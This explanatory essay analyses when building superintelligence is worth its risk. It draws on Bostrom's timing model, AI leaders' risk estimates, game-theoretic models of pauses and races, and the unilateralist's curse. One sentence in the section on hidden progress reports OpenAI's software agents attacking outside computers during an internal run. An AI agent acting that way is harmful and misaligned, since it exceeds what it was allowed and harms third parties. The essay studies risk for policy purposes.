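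The 97 per cent figure depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as a year now. If people discount future years by 3 per cent a year, Bostrom's assumptions give a limit of 44 per cent.

These limits also apply only to a choice between launching now and never launching. Bostrom then asks how long people should wait if safety research keeps reducing the risk. Suppose the risk today is 20 per cent and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Waiting a year lowers the risk by about two percentage points, but 2.5 per cent of people die during that year, though one in five of them would have died in a launch anyway. The gain and the loss almost balance, so the best delay is only eight months. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, a year's research removes about five points, and waiting is worth much more.

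The next table gives the best delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* when research removes a tenth of the risk each year. Each row adds one assumption to the row above it.

| Assumptions | 5% initial risk | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Future years discounted by 3% a year | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
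| Life after launch twice as good | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra years worth less to those who have many | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

The speed of research matters as much as the initial risk. If research halves the risk every year, the best delay in the first row is 2.6 years for an initial risk of 20 per cent and 3.9 years for one of 50 per cent. If research removes only a hundredth of the risk each year, people who face a 50 per cent risk should launch at once, because waiting would do them little good. With discounting, they should wait 29 years. Someone who is sure of the risk but unsure how fast safety research will go can't tell from this model whether to hurry.

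Bostrom expects the fastest progress on safety when researchers can work on the finished system, so he recommends reaching that stage quickly and then pausing, perhaps for months or a few years, before full deployment. A company can do this alone only if it is ahead, and he thinks any current lead is a few months. He allows that if American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, both might suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their largest data centres were idle.

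The case for a risky launch of superintelligence is also weaker if another treatment for ageing is on its way. Bostrom concedes that less powerful or specialised AI might produce one. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 per cent within five years, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for a much safer launch.

Bostrom presents this as one part of a larger question and doesn't derive a policy from it, but critics still see it as an argument for speed. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician aged 58, calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances and thinks the race threatens his own chances of reaching 65. He too is worried about the lifespan of someone already alive, so people can share Bostrom's concern for the living and still reject his conclusion if they think the danger is high and close.

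### The odds that AI leaders give

Jones and Bostrom calculate how much risk would be acceptable, but neither estimates the actual risk. Some heads of AI companies have done so in public. At an Axios conference in Washington on 17 September 2025, Amodei gave a 25 per cent chance that things would go "really, really badly", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). He gave the other 75 per cent to things going "really, really well". He had been asked about AI destroying humanity, but TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* takes his answer to cover serious misuse and threats to social systems too, so the 25 per cent shouldn't be read as the chance of extinction.

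Elon Musk, who heads xAI, has put the risk as high as 20 per cent, according to *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026). At the Abundance Summit in March 2024, he roughly agreed with an estimate of 10 to 20 per cent and said the likely good outcome outweighed the bad one. Other leaders avoid giving numbers. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in January 2023 that the worst case was "lights out for all of us". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told the podcaster Lex Fridman in July 2025 that the risk was not zero and probably not negligible.

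Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI do what people intend, wrote in September 2026 that he saw a more than 10 per cent chance of AI killing all humans within a decade. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reports that this was his personal view and that he considers the risk from today's models low. The typical machine-learning researcher in a 2022 survey put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5 per cent. People who work at AI companies may know more than outsiders, but they have no better way to measure the risk.

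Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives three reasons for continuing: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. In a January 2026 essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he called the arrival of powerful AI "turbulent and inevitable". If it is inevitable, a company cannot remove the danger by stopping, and can at most reduce it by staying. A company that puts the risk at 30 per cent without its work and 25 per cent with it could think that building makes the world safer.

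In posts quoted in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026), Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Nolan adds that OpenAI and Anthropic both hope more powerful models will work out how to make later ones safe. This could work, but the companies would have to build the more powerful models before they have the solution.

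Many people who put the risk above 10 per cent would still reject an indefinite ban, and Amodei is the best-known example. Their position is consistent, because a ban that never ended would give up the cures, and Jones's limits on the risk worth taking for longer lives are well above 10 per cent. But rejecting such a ban is not a reason to build now. In Bostrom's basic model, someone who thinks the risk is 20 per cent, and that research could halve it every year, should wait two and a half years. Someone who objects to an endless ban could also accept the Future of Life Institute's conditional one, unless they shared Bostrom's fear that a temporary ban might become permanent.

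### Taking worse odds when losing

Bostrom's heart patient accepts a dangerous operation because he will soon die without it. Political scientists have found the same logic in war and call it gambling for resurrection. George Downs and David Rocke used the term in a 1994 article about leaders who act against their country's interests by starting or prolonging wars. If a leader expects to lose power when the war ends, a worse defeat leaves him little worse off. Fighting on gives him some chance of victory, and other people suffer the consequences if he fails.

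In *War and Punishment* (2000), Hein Goemans explains Germany's conduct in the First World War by its rulers' fear that even a modest defeat would lead to their overthrow at home. As their prospects worsened, they did not lower their aims, and in 1917 they gambled on unrestricted submarine warfare, which helped bring the United States into the war against them.

A developer that is losing the AI race could have reason to gamble on a reckless release. Suppose a company values winning at 100 and a catastrophe at 0, and that a reckless release would lead to one or the other. If the company values a safe second place at 50, the release is worth the risk only if the chance of winning is above 50 per cent. If second place means bankruptcy, which the company values at 5, a 10 per cent chance of winning is enough, even with a 90 per cent chance of catastrophe.

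The same company can therefore be careful when it is ahead and reckless when it falls behind, so an estimate of how many actors would gamble can go out of date as soon as the order of the race changes. For the same reason, a leader may make its rivals more dangerous by leaving them nothing, while a tolerable second place would give them something to protect.

A deposed ruler can survive in exile, but an uncontrolled superintelligence might kill the person who built it along with everyone else. A losing developer would knowingly accept that risk only if they considered defeat almost as bad as death or expected to die soon anyway. Perhaps more often, they would persuade themselves that the danger was smaller than people said.

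### The bomb and the atmosphere

A small group of scientists has faced a decision of this kind before. In the summer of 1942, Robert Oppenheimer gathered physicists in Berkeley to study the design of an atomic bomb, which they feared Germany would build first. Edward Teller raised the possibility that the heat of the explosion would fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. If the reaction released enough energy to sustain itself, it might spread through the atmosphere and end life on Earth.

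Hans Bethe soon calculated that this was extremely unlikely, because the heated air would lose energy by radiation faster than the reactions could replace it. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the detailed argument in a report dated August 1946, a year after the first test. They found that a runaway reaction was unlikely to start, even under assumptions that favoured one. They still recommended further work because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support.

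Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, wrote in his memoirs that it would have been better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind. Many people who defend an AI race today rank defeat and extinction differently. According to a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, Compton would have stopped the work if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million. Hubinger's 10 per cent is over 30,000 times as high.

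The physicists had another advantage over AI developers, since they could calculate the danger from laws they largely understood. Even so, calculations about nuclear reactions were sometimes wrong. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with two and a half times the expected force, because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would add little to the explosion.

Fear of Germany explains why the scientists began the project, but not why they went ahead with the test in July 1945, after Germany had surrendered in May. By then the United States intended to use the bomb against Japan, which nobody expected to build one of its own. Because the project was secret, the public also had no say in whether to accept the risk, however small.

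### Whose lives are at stake

Jacob Coxon made a similar complaint about AI when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. After three years training models there and at OpenAI, he wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports his argument that the companies' safety work is real but not enough to withstand the pressure on it, and that private companies should not decide alone whether to take this gamble.

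Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that some critics see warnings like this as a way to advertise how powerful a company's products are. That is hard to believe of Coxon, who told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. His sincerity doesn't show that he is right about the risk, but his objection about who decides would stand even if the risk were much lower.

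The surgery comparison fails on consent. A heart patient agrees to his own operation, whereas a company that launched superintelligence would be risking the lives of eight billion people, including children and everyone who had refused. A defender can reply that delay also harms people without their consent. A dying woman who would gladly take the risk loses her only chance if others make her wait. This reply has some force, since no policy will have everyone's agreement, but that is a reason to decide through some public process, and it gives a company no special right to decide. If delay proves to be a mistake, the survivors can also still build superintelligence later, but nobody would be left to correct a mistake that caused extinction.

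The gambler may also get much more of the gains than other people, though everyone bears the loss. Both sets of calculations largely leave this problem out. Jones's planner acts for everyone, and in Bostrom's model everyone gets the treatment that greatly extends life. Bostrom sets aside how countries and companies would divide the other gains. If someone thinks she has only a one in ten chance of ever getting the treatment, the highest risk worth taking for her falls from 44 per cent to about 7 per cent, with future years discounted at 3 per cent.

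Jones's formulas suggest that greater wealth is a weak reason for the people in charge to gamble. With γ = 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American should accept a 14 per cent risk of death in exchange for unlimited wealth. Someone who consumes ten times the average should accept less than 1 per cent, because more money would add so little to their welfare. A rich executive therefore needs another motive, such as a longer life, power, fame or fear of a rival. Bostrom likewise finds that poor, sick and old people have the most to gain from an early launch. They have almost no influence over when it happens, and their share of the benefits would depend on what the winners chose to do.

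Amodei argues that the danger depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing inside, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He therefore rejects the picture of AI development as rolling "grim cosmic dice" with set odds. Good choices by one company can also improve the others, because researchers prefer to work for a responsible employer and competitors then copy its practices. On this view, his own 25 per cent estimate could be a forecast of how people would behave as much as a fact about the technology.

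He is surely right that the odds are not fixed, but developers don't yet know how to make them good. The week Coxon resigned, Hubinger wrote that Anthropic has no plan for making superintelligence safe and is not clearly on track to get one. If care lowers the risk, that also strengthens the case for waiting, since in Bostrom's model waiting is worthwhile only because research makes a later launch safer. Amodei accepts part of this argument in calling for pacing.

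His argument also leaves Coxon's objection largely unanswered, because a surgeon who can improve the odds still needs the patient's permission. But Amodei proposes laws on how companies test powerful AI and how fast they develop it, which would give elected governments a say in the decision, at least in countries that pass them.

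## The case that restraint can serve each side's own interest

Even a government or company that cared only about itself might want to stop trying to build superintelligence, because an uncontrolled one would harm its builder too. Whether self-interest is enough to stop it depends on how large the risk is and what its rival is likely to do.

### When neither side would break a pause

Suppose two developers can each build superintelligence or pause. If both pause, nobody builds it and both get 0. Let *W* be the value of winning, *D* the size of the loss in a catastrophe and *p* the probability of one. A developer that builds while its rival pauses can expect:

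(1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*

This is below 0 when *p* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *D*), and the developer then does better to pause too. The threshold falls as the catastrophe gets worse:

| Loss in a catastrophe, compared with the gain from winning | Risk above which a developer would keep a joint pause |
|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 9 times as large | 10% |
| 99 times as large | 1% |

Musk roughly estimates the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 20 per cent. Anyone who agrees, and who thinks a catastrophe would be more than nine times as bad as winning would be good, has a selfish reason to keep to a joint pause.

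A rival that builds changes the calculation. Let *L* be what a developer loses if its rival wins and keeps control of its AI. If both build and have equal chances of winning, each can expect (1 − *p*)(*W* − *L*)/2 − *pD*. A developer that pauses while the other builds can expect −(1 − *p*)*L* − *pD*. The expected loss from catastrophe, *pD*, is the same in either case, as it is in Tan's model, so building is always the better reply to a rival that builds, by (1 − *p*)(*W* + *L*)/2.

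When the risk is above the threshold, the developers are in the stag hunt that Katzke and Futerman describe. Below it, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, or in deadlock if they also prefer a joint race to a joint pause.

The loss from coming second has no effect on the threshold, because a developer whose rival has paused has nobody to lose to. It does affect how confident a developer must be that its rival will pause too. Suppose winning is worth 1, coming second is worth −1, a catastrophe is worth −9 and the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent. Breaking a joint pause would leave a developer 1 worse off on average, and pausing while its rival races would leave it 0.8 worse off than racing too. It should pause if it thinks its rival is at least 44 per cent likely to do the same. If coming second were as bad as a catastrophe, it would need to be 80 per cent sure. If coming second were worth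 −1 but the risk were 50 per cent, 11 per cent would be enough.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that all-out acceleration is the only stable outcome even though every developer would prefer coordinated restraint. It argues that falling behind is a certain and immediate loss, while a catastrophe is only possible and would come later. Like Tan's result, this argument applies to a developer whose rivals are already racing. If they have all paused, the developer only has to decide whether winning is worth the risk. Acceleration is the only stable outcome if winning is worth it, which requires the risk to be below the threshold.

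### A careful side and a gambler

Two rivals can face the same risk and have different thresholds, because they may value the outcomes differently. In this invented example, the risk is 20 per cent, and both sides value winning at 1 and coming second at −1. The careful side values a catastrophe at −9, and the gambler values it at −1. In each pair of payoffs, the careful side's comes first.

| | Gambler pauses | Gambler builds |
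|---|---|---|
| **Careful side pauses** | 0, 0 | −2.6, 0.6 |
| **Careful side builds** | −1.0, −1.0 | −1.8, −0.2 |

The careful side's threshold is 10 per cent, so it would pause if the gambler did. The gambler's threshold is 50 per cent, and it gains 0.6 by building alone. The careful side expects this and builds too, because it gets −1.8 by building and −2.6 by pausing. One gambler is therefore enough to start a race in which the careful side loses a great deal.

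But the gambler also loses from the joint race, getting −0.2 instead of the 0 it would get from a joint pause, which makes it a tempted gambler. It would hold back if it expected the careful side to notice and follow, or if a penalty took away more than the 0.6 it could gain.

An unconditional gambler has to expect more than 0 from a joint race. In the formulas above, this happens when *p* is below (*W* − *L*)/(*W* − *L* + 2*D*), which requires coming second to cost less than winning gains. For a gambler with *W* and *D* both equal to 1, the limits are:

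| Cost of coming second | Risk below which the gambler prefers a joint race to a joint pause |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 0.9 | 4.8% |
| 0.5 | 20% |
| 0 | 33% |

Between these limits and 50 per cent, the gambler is only tempted, and above 50 per cent it would keep a joint pause. A milder defeat therefore gives a losing developer something to protect, as in the example of the company facing bankruptcy, but it also makes the race less frightening to enter.

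The second effect is strong here because a joint pause is worth nothing, as though it lasted forever. If the pause instead leads to safer superintelligence later, and the gambler values this at 0.5, the result can change. A gambler who loses nothing by coming second and faces a 20 per cent risk expects 0.2 from a joint race, so it now prefers the pause. It would still rather build alone, which has an expected value of 0.6, so it has become a tempted gambler. A moratorium with a believable end is easier to defend against such an actor than a permanent ban.

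A side can also gamble because it is optimistic. If the careful side thought the risk was 5 per cent instead of 20, it would expect to gain 0.5 by building alone, even though it still counted a catastrophe as a loss of 9. Only evidence about the dangers of its own work could then persuade it to hold back. If each side trusted its own system and feared only its rival's, neither would keep a joint pause.

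### When one state is ahead

Rivals are seldom exactly level, and a lead changes what each of them risks by waiting. Roussel and colleagues study this in a preprint of May 2026, which has not been through peer review. Most of them work at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and two belong to the Future of Life Institute, which is campaigning for the ban. Their model has four variables:

- the capability gap between the leading state and the trailing one
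- the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1
- the cost of losing control, *C*, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1
- technological uncertainty, σ

Each state either races, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its AI completely safe. A state that pauses can still win, though its chances are lower if the other state races. This is an important difference from the simpler game above, where a developer that paused left the outcome entirely to its rival.

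Let *A* be the winner's advantage, *r* the risk of racing, and *m* a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice. A state does better to pause:

- if its rival pauses, when *C* is above (*A*/*r*)(1 − e^(−*r*/σ))*m* − 1
- if its rival races, when *C* is above ((1 − *r*)*A*/*r*)(e^(*r*/σ) − 1)*m* − 1

These thresholds divide the possible contests into four kinds, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption, Trust, Subversion and Safe Harmony. The next table lists the values of *C* for each when the winner takes everything and σ is 0.1.

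| Leader's chance of winning on equal terms | Preemption: both race | Trust: a joint race and a joint pause are both stable | Subversion: the leader pauses and the laggard races | Safe Harmony: both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | None | Above 8.9 |
| 73% | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | None | Above 4.3 |
| 90% | Below 1.0 | None | 1.0 to 3.7 | Above 3.7 |

For two evenly matched states, a joint pause is stable once losing control is more than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. That is a modest requirement if losing control could mean extinction. But a joint race also remains stable until that ratio reaches 8.9.

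Subversion requires a large lead. In the last row, where *C* is 2, the laggard has a 10 per cent chance of winning if both states pause. If it races while the leader pauses, its chance rises to 33 per cent, which is worth the extra danger. The leader knows the laggard will race, and pauses anyway. The leader's chance of winning falls from 90 to 67 per cent, but its own AI can no longer cause the disaster it fears. The overall risk of catastrophe is then 5 per cent, compared with 15 per cent if both race.

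The leader's restraint therefore serves its own interest and reduces the danger, even though the laggard doesn't slow down in return. This is a counterexample to the claim that restraint by only some actors doesn't reduce the danger, although it depends on the leader having a good chance of winning at the slower pace.

In a column for The New Indian Express, the policy specialist Aditya Sinha applies this part of the model to Amodei's first essay on pacing. The essay calls for American developers to slow down while export controls keep China behind. Sinha objects that controls cannot end Subversion, because it ends when the laggard comes to fear a catastrophe more, and chip shortages don't increase that fear.

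The formulas support him on the laggard's choice. If the leader's chance of winning on equal terms rises from 90 to 99 per cent, the laggard must fear catastrophe even more before it will pause, because it has so little to lose by racing. But the laggard's chance of overtaking a paused leader falls from 33 to 4 per cent, and the overall risk of catastrophe falls from 5 per cent to less than 1 per cent. Controls could therefore make the laggard's gamble much less dangerous to everyone else, even if the laggard remained as willing to take it.

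The choice of 15 per cent affects all these figures. Sinha calls it a survey median, but Roussel and colleagues chose it themselves from survey figures ranging from about 5 per cent for extinction to 31 per cent for a bad or extremely bad outcome. For two evenly matched states, a joint pause becomes stable at a cost of 2.9 if racing carries a 5 per cent risk, and at 0.6 if it carries a 30 per cent risk.

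A smaller winner's advantage also makes a pause easier. Lowering it from 1 to 0.7 cuts the cost needed for a stable joint pause from 1.6 to 0.8. Doubling σ has about the same effect. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in their formulas one state always wins. σ works more like luck, because a state gains less by cutting corners when σ is higher. A government that doubted superintelligence was possible might pause for that reason, or might see no need for an agreement.

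Roussel and colleagues don't estimate *C* for any actual government, but they argue that the perceived cost is rising. They cite a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which over 30,000 people signed, and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park later that year. These show that worry has spread, but not how any leader would weigh a loss of control against defeat by a rival. Roussel and colleagues conclude that competition still dominates.

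### Firms that can respond to each other

In the models so far, each side chooses once. Real developers can watch a rival and change speed in response. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) show in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* that this can be enough to sustain restraint between two firms that care only about profit.

Each firm chooses a speed of development at every moment, from 0 (a complete pause) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold marks the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, and it advances at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1. While the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms face a risk of disaster, which may grow as that firm gets further above it. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Until then, a firm's own progress at full speed makes its profits grow at a rate α, and its rival's makes them shrink at a smaller rate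 β.

Pacing means that both firms advance along the threshold at speed *g*, where there is no risk. If one speeds up, the other starts racing to catch it. The firm that broke away gains almost no lead, and has merely exchanged joint pacing for a joint race. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the hazard, which is the yearly rate at which disaster strikes once the firms are above the threshold:

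- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is stable and permanent pacing is not.
- Between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing are both stable.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is stable and racing is not.

If the hazard grows with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with the constant hazard that would make racing equally attractive.

Some invented figures show where the limits come from. Suppose a firm's own racing adds 30 percentage points a year to its profit growth, a racing rival takes away 20, and safe development moves at half the racing speed. Two racing firms then grow by 10 per cent a year, and two pacing firms by 5. Racing together gains them 5 points of growth, so they prefer it to pacing together when the hazard is below 5 per cent a year. Below that level the firms are in deadlock, and each is an unconditional gambler.

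The upper limit in this example is 15 per cent. A firm that halves its speed while its rival keeps racing gives up 15 points of growth, but if it has a small lead, it can hold the most advanced AI at the safety threshold until the rival catches up. When the hazard is above 15 per cent, that short period of safety is worth the lost growth, so racing forever is no longer either firm's best reply. Between 5 and 15 per cent, both firms would be better off if both paced, but neither can bring that about alone if it expects the other to race.

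Faster safety research lowers both limits. If safety advanced at four-fifths of the racing speed, the limits would be 2 and 6 per cent. The firms would give up less growth by pacing, so a smaller danger would justify it. Funding safety research could therefore make an agreement easier to keep, as well as making the technology less dangerous.

These firms count only their own lost profits. The firms in the first example would accept a 4 per cent yearly chance of destroying everything, which would horrify most people. An owner who also cared about staying alive, or a government that cared about its citizens, would start to prefer pacing at a lower level of danger.

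The firms' choice also depends on where they start. If capabilities are already above the safety threshold, the firms have to pause until safety catches up, and they remain in danger while they wait. In the first example, suppose the hazard is 10 per cent a year and the firms discount future profits by 20 per cent a year. They will wait if safety can catch up within about 2.3 years. If it needs longer, they will race, though they would have been willing to pace had they started at the threshold. If bringing the risk very low takes many years, as Lifland expects, firms like these might want an agreement at the outset but no longer want it once the danger is plain.

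### Progress that rivals can't see

AI companies use new models internally before releasing them, so a rival may not know how far ahead a company is. To study this, Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay between when a firm develops a capability and when it deploys the result. The rival can see the result only once it is deployed.

A firm that secretly abandons pacing can now race for the whole delay before its rival responds. By then its lead equals the delay multiplied by 1 − *g*. If both firms race at full speed afterwards, the rival never closes the gap, and the firm that cheated earns higher profits until disaster strikes. A longer delay makes cheating more attractive because it produces a larger lead.

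With the same invented figures, pacing can survive a delay in discovery of about eight months if the hazard is 6 per cent a year. At 10 per cent it can survive a delay of about four years, because the race that follows discovery is much more dangerous. Above 15 per cent pacing survives any delay, and below 5 per cent the firms won't pace even if they can see everything. Secrecy is therefore most harmful when the danger only just justifies restraint. A joint race is also stable if there is any delay, so openness can make pacing possible without guaranteeing it.

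Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress. One way is to let outside evaluators work inside the company, which Amodei also proposes. A company that wants its rivals to pace their development has a selfish reason to accept such inspectors, since they let it prove it is doing the same.

The model optimistically assumes that a firm learns its rival's exact capability once the delay is over and that nobody ever raises a false alarm. In practice, one wrong report of cheating could set off the race that was supposed to deter cheating. The model also assumes that internal systems are harmless until deployment. But in the summer of 2026, The New Indian Express recounts, OpenAI's software agents attacked outside computers during one of the company's internal runs. A secret race could therefore cause a disaster before anyone discovered the race.

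### A rival that might never stop

In all these models, each side can predict the other fairly easily because both know the dangers and respond to them sensibly. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask what happens when a firm fears that its rival is a "crazy type" that will never stop, whatever the danger. For the firm, such a rival is as bad as an unconditional gambler.

In this earlier model, a firm can stop only once, and the danger ends when both firms have stopped. If each firm is sure that its rival is sensible and will immediately see it stop, neither goes beyond the point at which a firm would stop if the other had already stopped. The result extends to any number of firms, because each knows that the others will see it stop, that the next will then have reason to stop, and so on down to the last.

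Doubt about the rival breaks this chain. A firm that stops first gives up its progress, and gets nothing for it if the other never stops. Fudenberg and Koh identify three levels of trust:

- With low trust, every firm races until disaster strikes.
- With medium trust, sensible firms may all stop at once, or may all race.
- With high trust, two sensible firms are unlikely to race forever.

The trust required can be small. In the main numerical example, continuing is very dangerous compared with what it earns. If news that a firm has stopped takes two units of time on average to reach its rival, trust is low when a firm puts the chance that its rival is sensible below 9 per cent, and high when it puts that chance above 17 per cent. If each firm thinks its rival is equally likely to be sensible or crazy, the chance that two sensible firms race forever is at most 4 per cent. When the technology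 is only slightly too dangerous to be worth continuing, the firms need trust of about 38 per cent before they will stop, according to the same formulas.

Getting news of a rival's actions sooner can at first make restraint harder. Two firms that mean to stop on the same day may each be tempted to carry on until they have proof that the other has stopped. A firm loses less by waiting when the news arrives faster, so the temptation grows. In one case with little trust, the joint stop fails when the average delay is cut from 2.5 units of time to 1. Restraint returns only when the delay falls below about 0.6, because a firm can then stop first and expect a sensible rival to follow quickly. Better monitoring is still worth having, but a modest improvement may not help if the parties distrust each other.

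Fudenberg and Koh also consider a danger that remains after the firms stop. If that risk is constant, it does nothing to end the race, however severe it is, because stopping doesn't remove it. A higher risk can even prolong the race, because the firms have less of a future to protect. Fear therefore supports restraint only among actors who believe restraint would make them safer.

More players also make trust harder. In the first example of this section, a developer needed to be 44 per cent sure that its one rival would pause. With four such rivals deciding independently, it would need to be about 80 per cent sure of each. The threshold *W*/(*W* + *D*) is the same for any number of developers, so each would still keep a pause that all the others kept, but it would be less confident that they all would.

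### What a gambler changes

Most of these results assume that the players consider a catastrophe equally bad. When they don't, and each side has to choose once without seeing the other's choice, a joint pause is stable only if the risk is above both sides' thresholds, so one side that is tempted to gamble is enough to defeat it.

The result on pacing is more robust. In one version of *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let the two firms have different profits. They find that when the hazard is low enough to make the threat of a race believable, permanent pacing can last if and only if each firm would earn more from it than from a permanent race. This condition doesn't require a firm to dislike building alone. The tempted gambler in the earlier example meets the condition because it would lose 0.2 in a joint race, but an unconditional gambler does not.

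Some unconditional gamblers may have overlooked the risk of war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to end in war, and none of the models above includes war. A gambler that expected to gain 0.2 from a joint race would prefer a joint pause if it thought the added danger of war would reduce its expected payoff by more than that. This wouldn't persuade a start-up with no country to defend, but it could matter to the US or Chinese government.

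A careful state can reduce the danger by pausing alone, even if nothing persuades the gambler to hold back, though how much depends on the careful state's lead. Roussel and colleagues assume that both states see the same cost in losing control, but their formulas also work if each state has its own. If the careful state is far enough ahead to win nine times in ten on equal terms, its pause cuts the risk of catastrophe from 15 to 5 per cent. If the two states are level and the careful one pauses, the gambler wins 82 per cent of the time and the risk falls only from 15 to 12 per cent. The careful state would pause in that case only if it thought losing control was almost nine times as bad as a safe win was good. Otherwise it will race too, unless it has some way to slow the gambler down.

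## Whether one holdout is enough to defeat an agreement

One actor willing to gamble can defeat an agreement between two states. The more actors are able to build superintelligence, the more likely it is that at least one is willing to gamble, even if each is probably careful.

### The most optimistic actor decides

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this problem can arise even when no one is selfish. They imagine several people who all want what is best for everyone, any of whom could take some step alone. Each person estimates the step's value and takes it if the estimate is above zero. A harmful step is therefore taken if even one person misjudges it badly enough. The person who most underestimates the harm decides for the whole group, and a larger group is more likely to contain someone who is badly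 wrong.

One example is Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner who had a dozen or two rabbits shipped from England to Australia in 1859. He thought a few rabbits could do little harm. Many other people could have imported rabbits and hadn't, but their restraint made no difference once Austin's rabbits had bred and overrun the farmland.

If *n* actors decide independently, and each has a chance *q* of wrongly going ahead, the chance that all of them hold back is (1 − *q*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

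| Chance that each actor goes ahead | 3 actors | 10 actors | 100 actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 14% | 40% | 99% |
| 10% | 27% | 65% | Over 99.9% |
| 20% | 49% | 89% | Over 99.9% |

If the chance that at least one actor goes ahead is to stay at 10 per cent, three actors can each have a 3.5 per cent chance of going ahead. With ten actors, the figure falls to about 1 per cent each, and with a hundred, to 0.1 per cent.

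AI developers don't decide independently, since they read the same research and hire each other's staff. If ten companies always made the same decision, the chance that at least one went ahead would be no higher than for a single company. Shared mistakes make a lone holdout less likely than in the table, but they also make it more likely that every company goes ahead.

A well-meaning actor can also correct for the curse without talking to anyone. If she is the only person who thinks a step is worth taking, she is probably wrong. In one example from Bostrom and colleagues, someone acting alone should go ahead whenever her estimate of the step's value is above zero. With four actors, she should do so only if her estimate is larger than a typical error. A gambler who wants the prize for himself has no reason to make this correction.

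Fear of a rival can also undo restraint. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium might lead to an enormously powerful explosion, and he resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he confided in colleagues because the Germans might be working on a bomb. Bostrom and colleagues credit him with setting off the British bomb project. Rotblat later decided that he had overestimated the German threat.

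The same arithmetic works against any agreement that needs everyone's consent. If ten governments are each 90 per cent likely to ratify a treaty, and all of them must ratify it, the treaty has a 35 per cent chance of taking effect. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it, and the United States and China are among those that haven't. An AI treaty that came into force with most of the important signatures would at least avoid giving every reluctant government a veto.

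*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply to Bostrom and colleagues, points out that they concede history does not clearly support their advice to defer to the group. People who act against the majority are often right. But the advice matters most for mistakes nobody can undo, such as creating an uncontrolled superintelligence.

A more serious limitation for the argument about AI is that the formula's result depends on how many actors might try. Suppose ten actors each have a 10 per cent chance of trying, and the others can stop nine attempts in ten. The chance that anyone succeeds falls from 65 per cent to just under 10. With a hundred actors and the same defences, it is still 63 per cent. Good defences can therefore offset the risk from a few gamblers, but not from a large number of them.

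### What stopping everyone would require

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), considers a world in which the group of actors includes everyone. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back.

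His main example is an alternative history in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Almost everyone would be horrified at using it. But a few people in every million would be hateful, deluded, greedy or curious enough to use it, and they would start destroying cities.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake. People and governments also have a wide range of motives, and a few are willing to destroy civilisation at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad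 as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

Persuading most of the dangerous people would not help much. Bostrom thinks that halving their number might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because a few people would be enough to cause a catastrophe. States would have to watch everyone closely enough to interrupt any attempt to cause one, and some global authority would have to make sure that every state did so. He imagines requiring everyone to wear a tag with cameras and microphones around the neck, with software checking for suspicious behaviour. At $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. He doesn't recommend it, since a tyrant could use it too, and he regards the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question.

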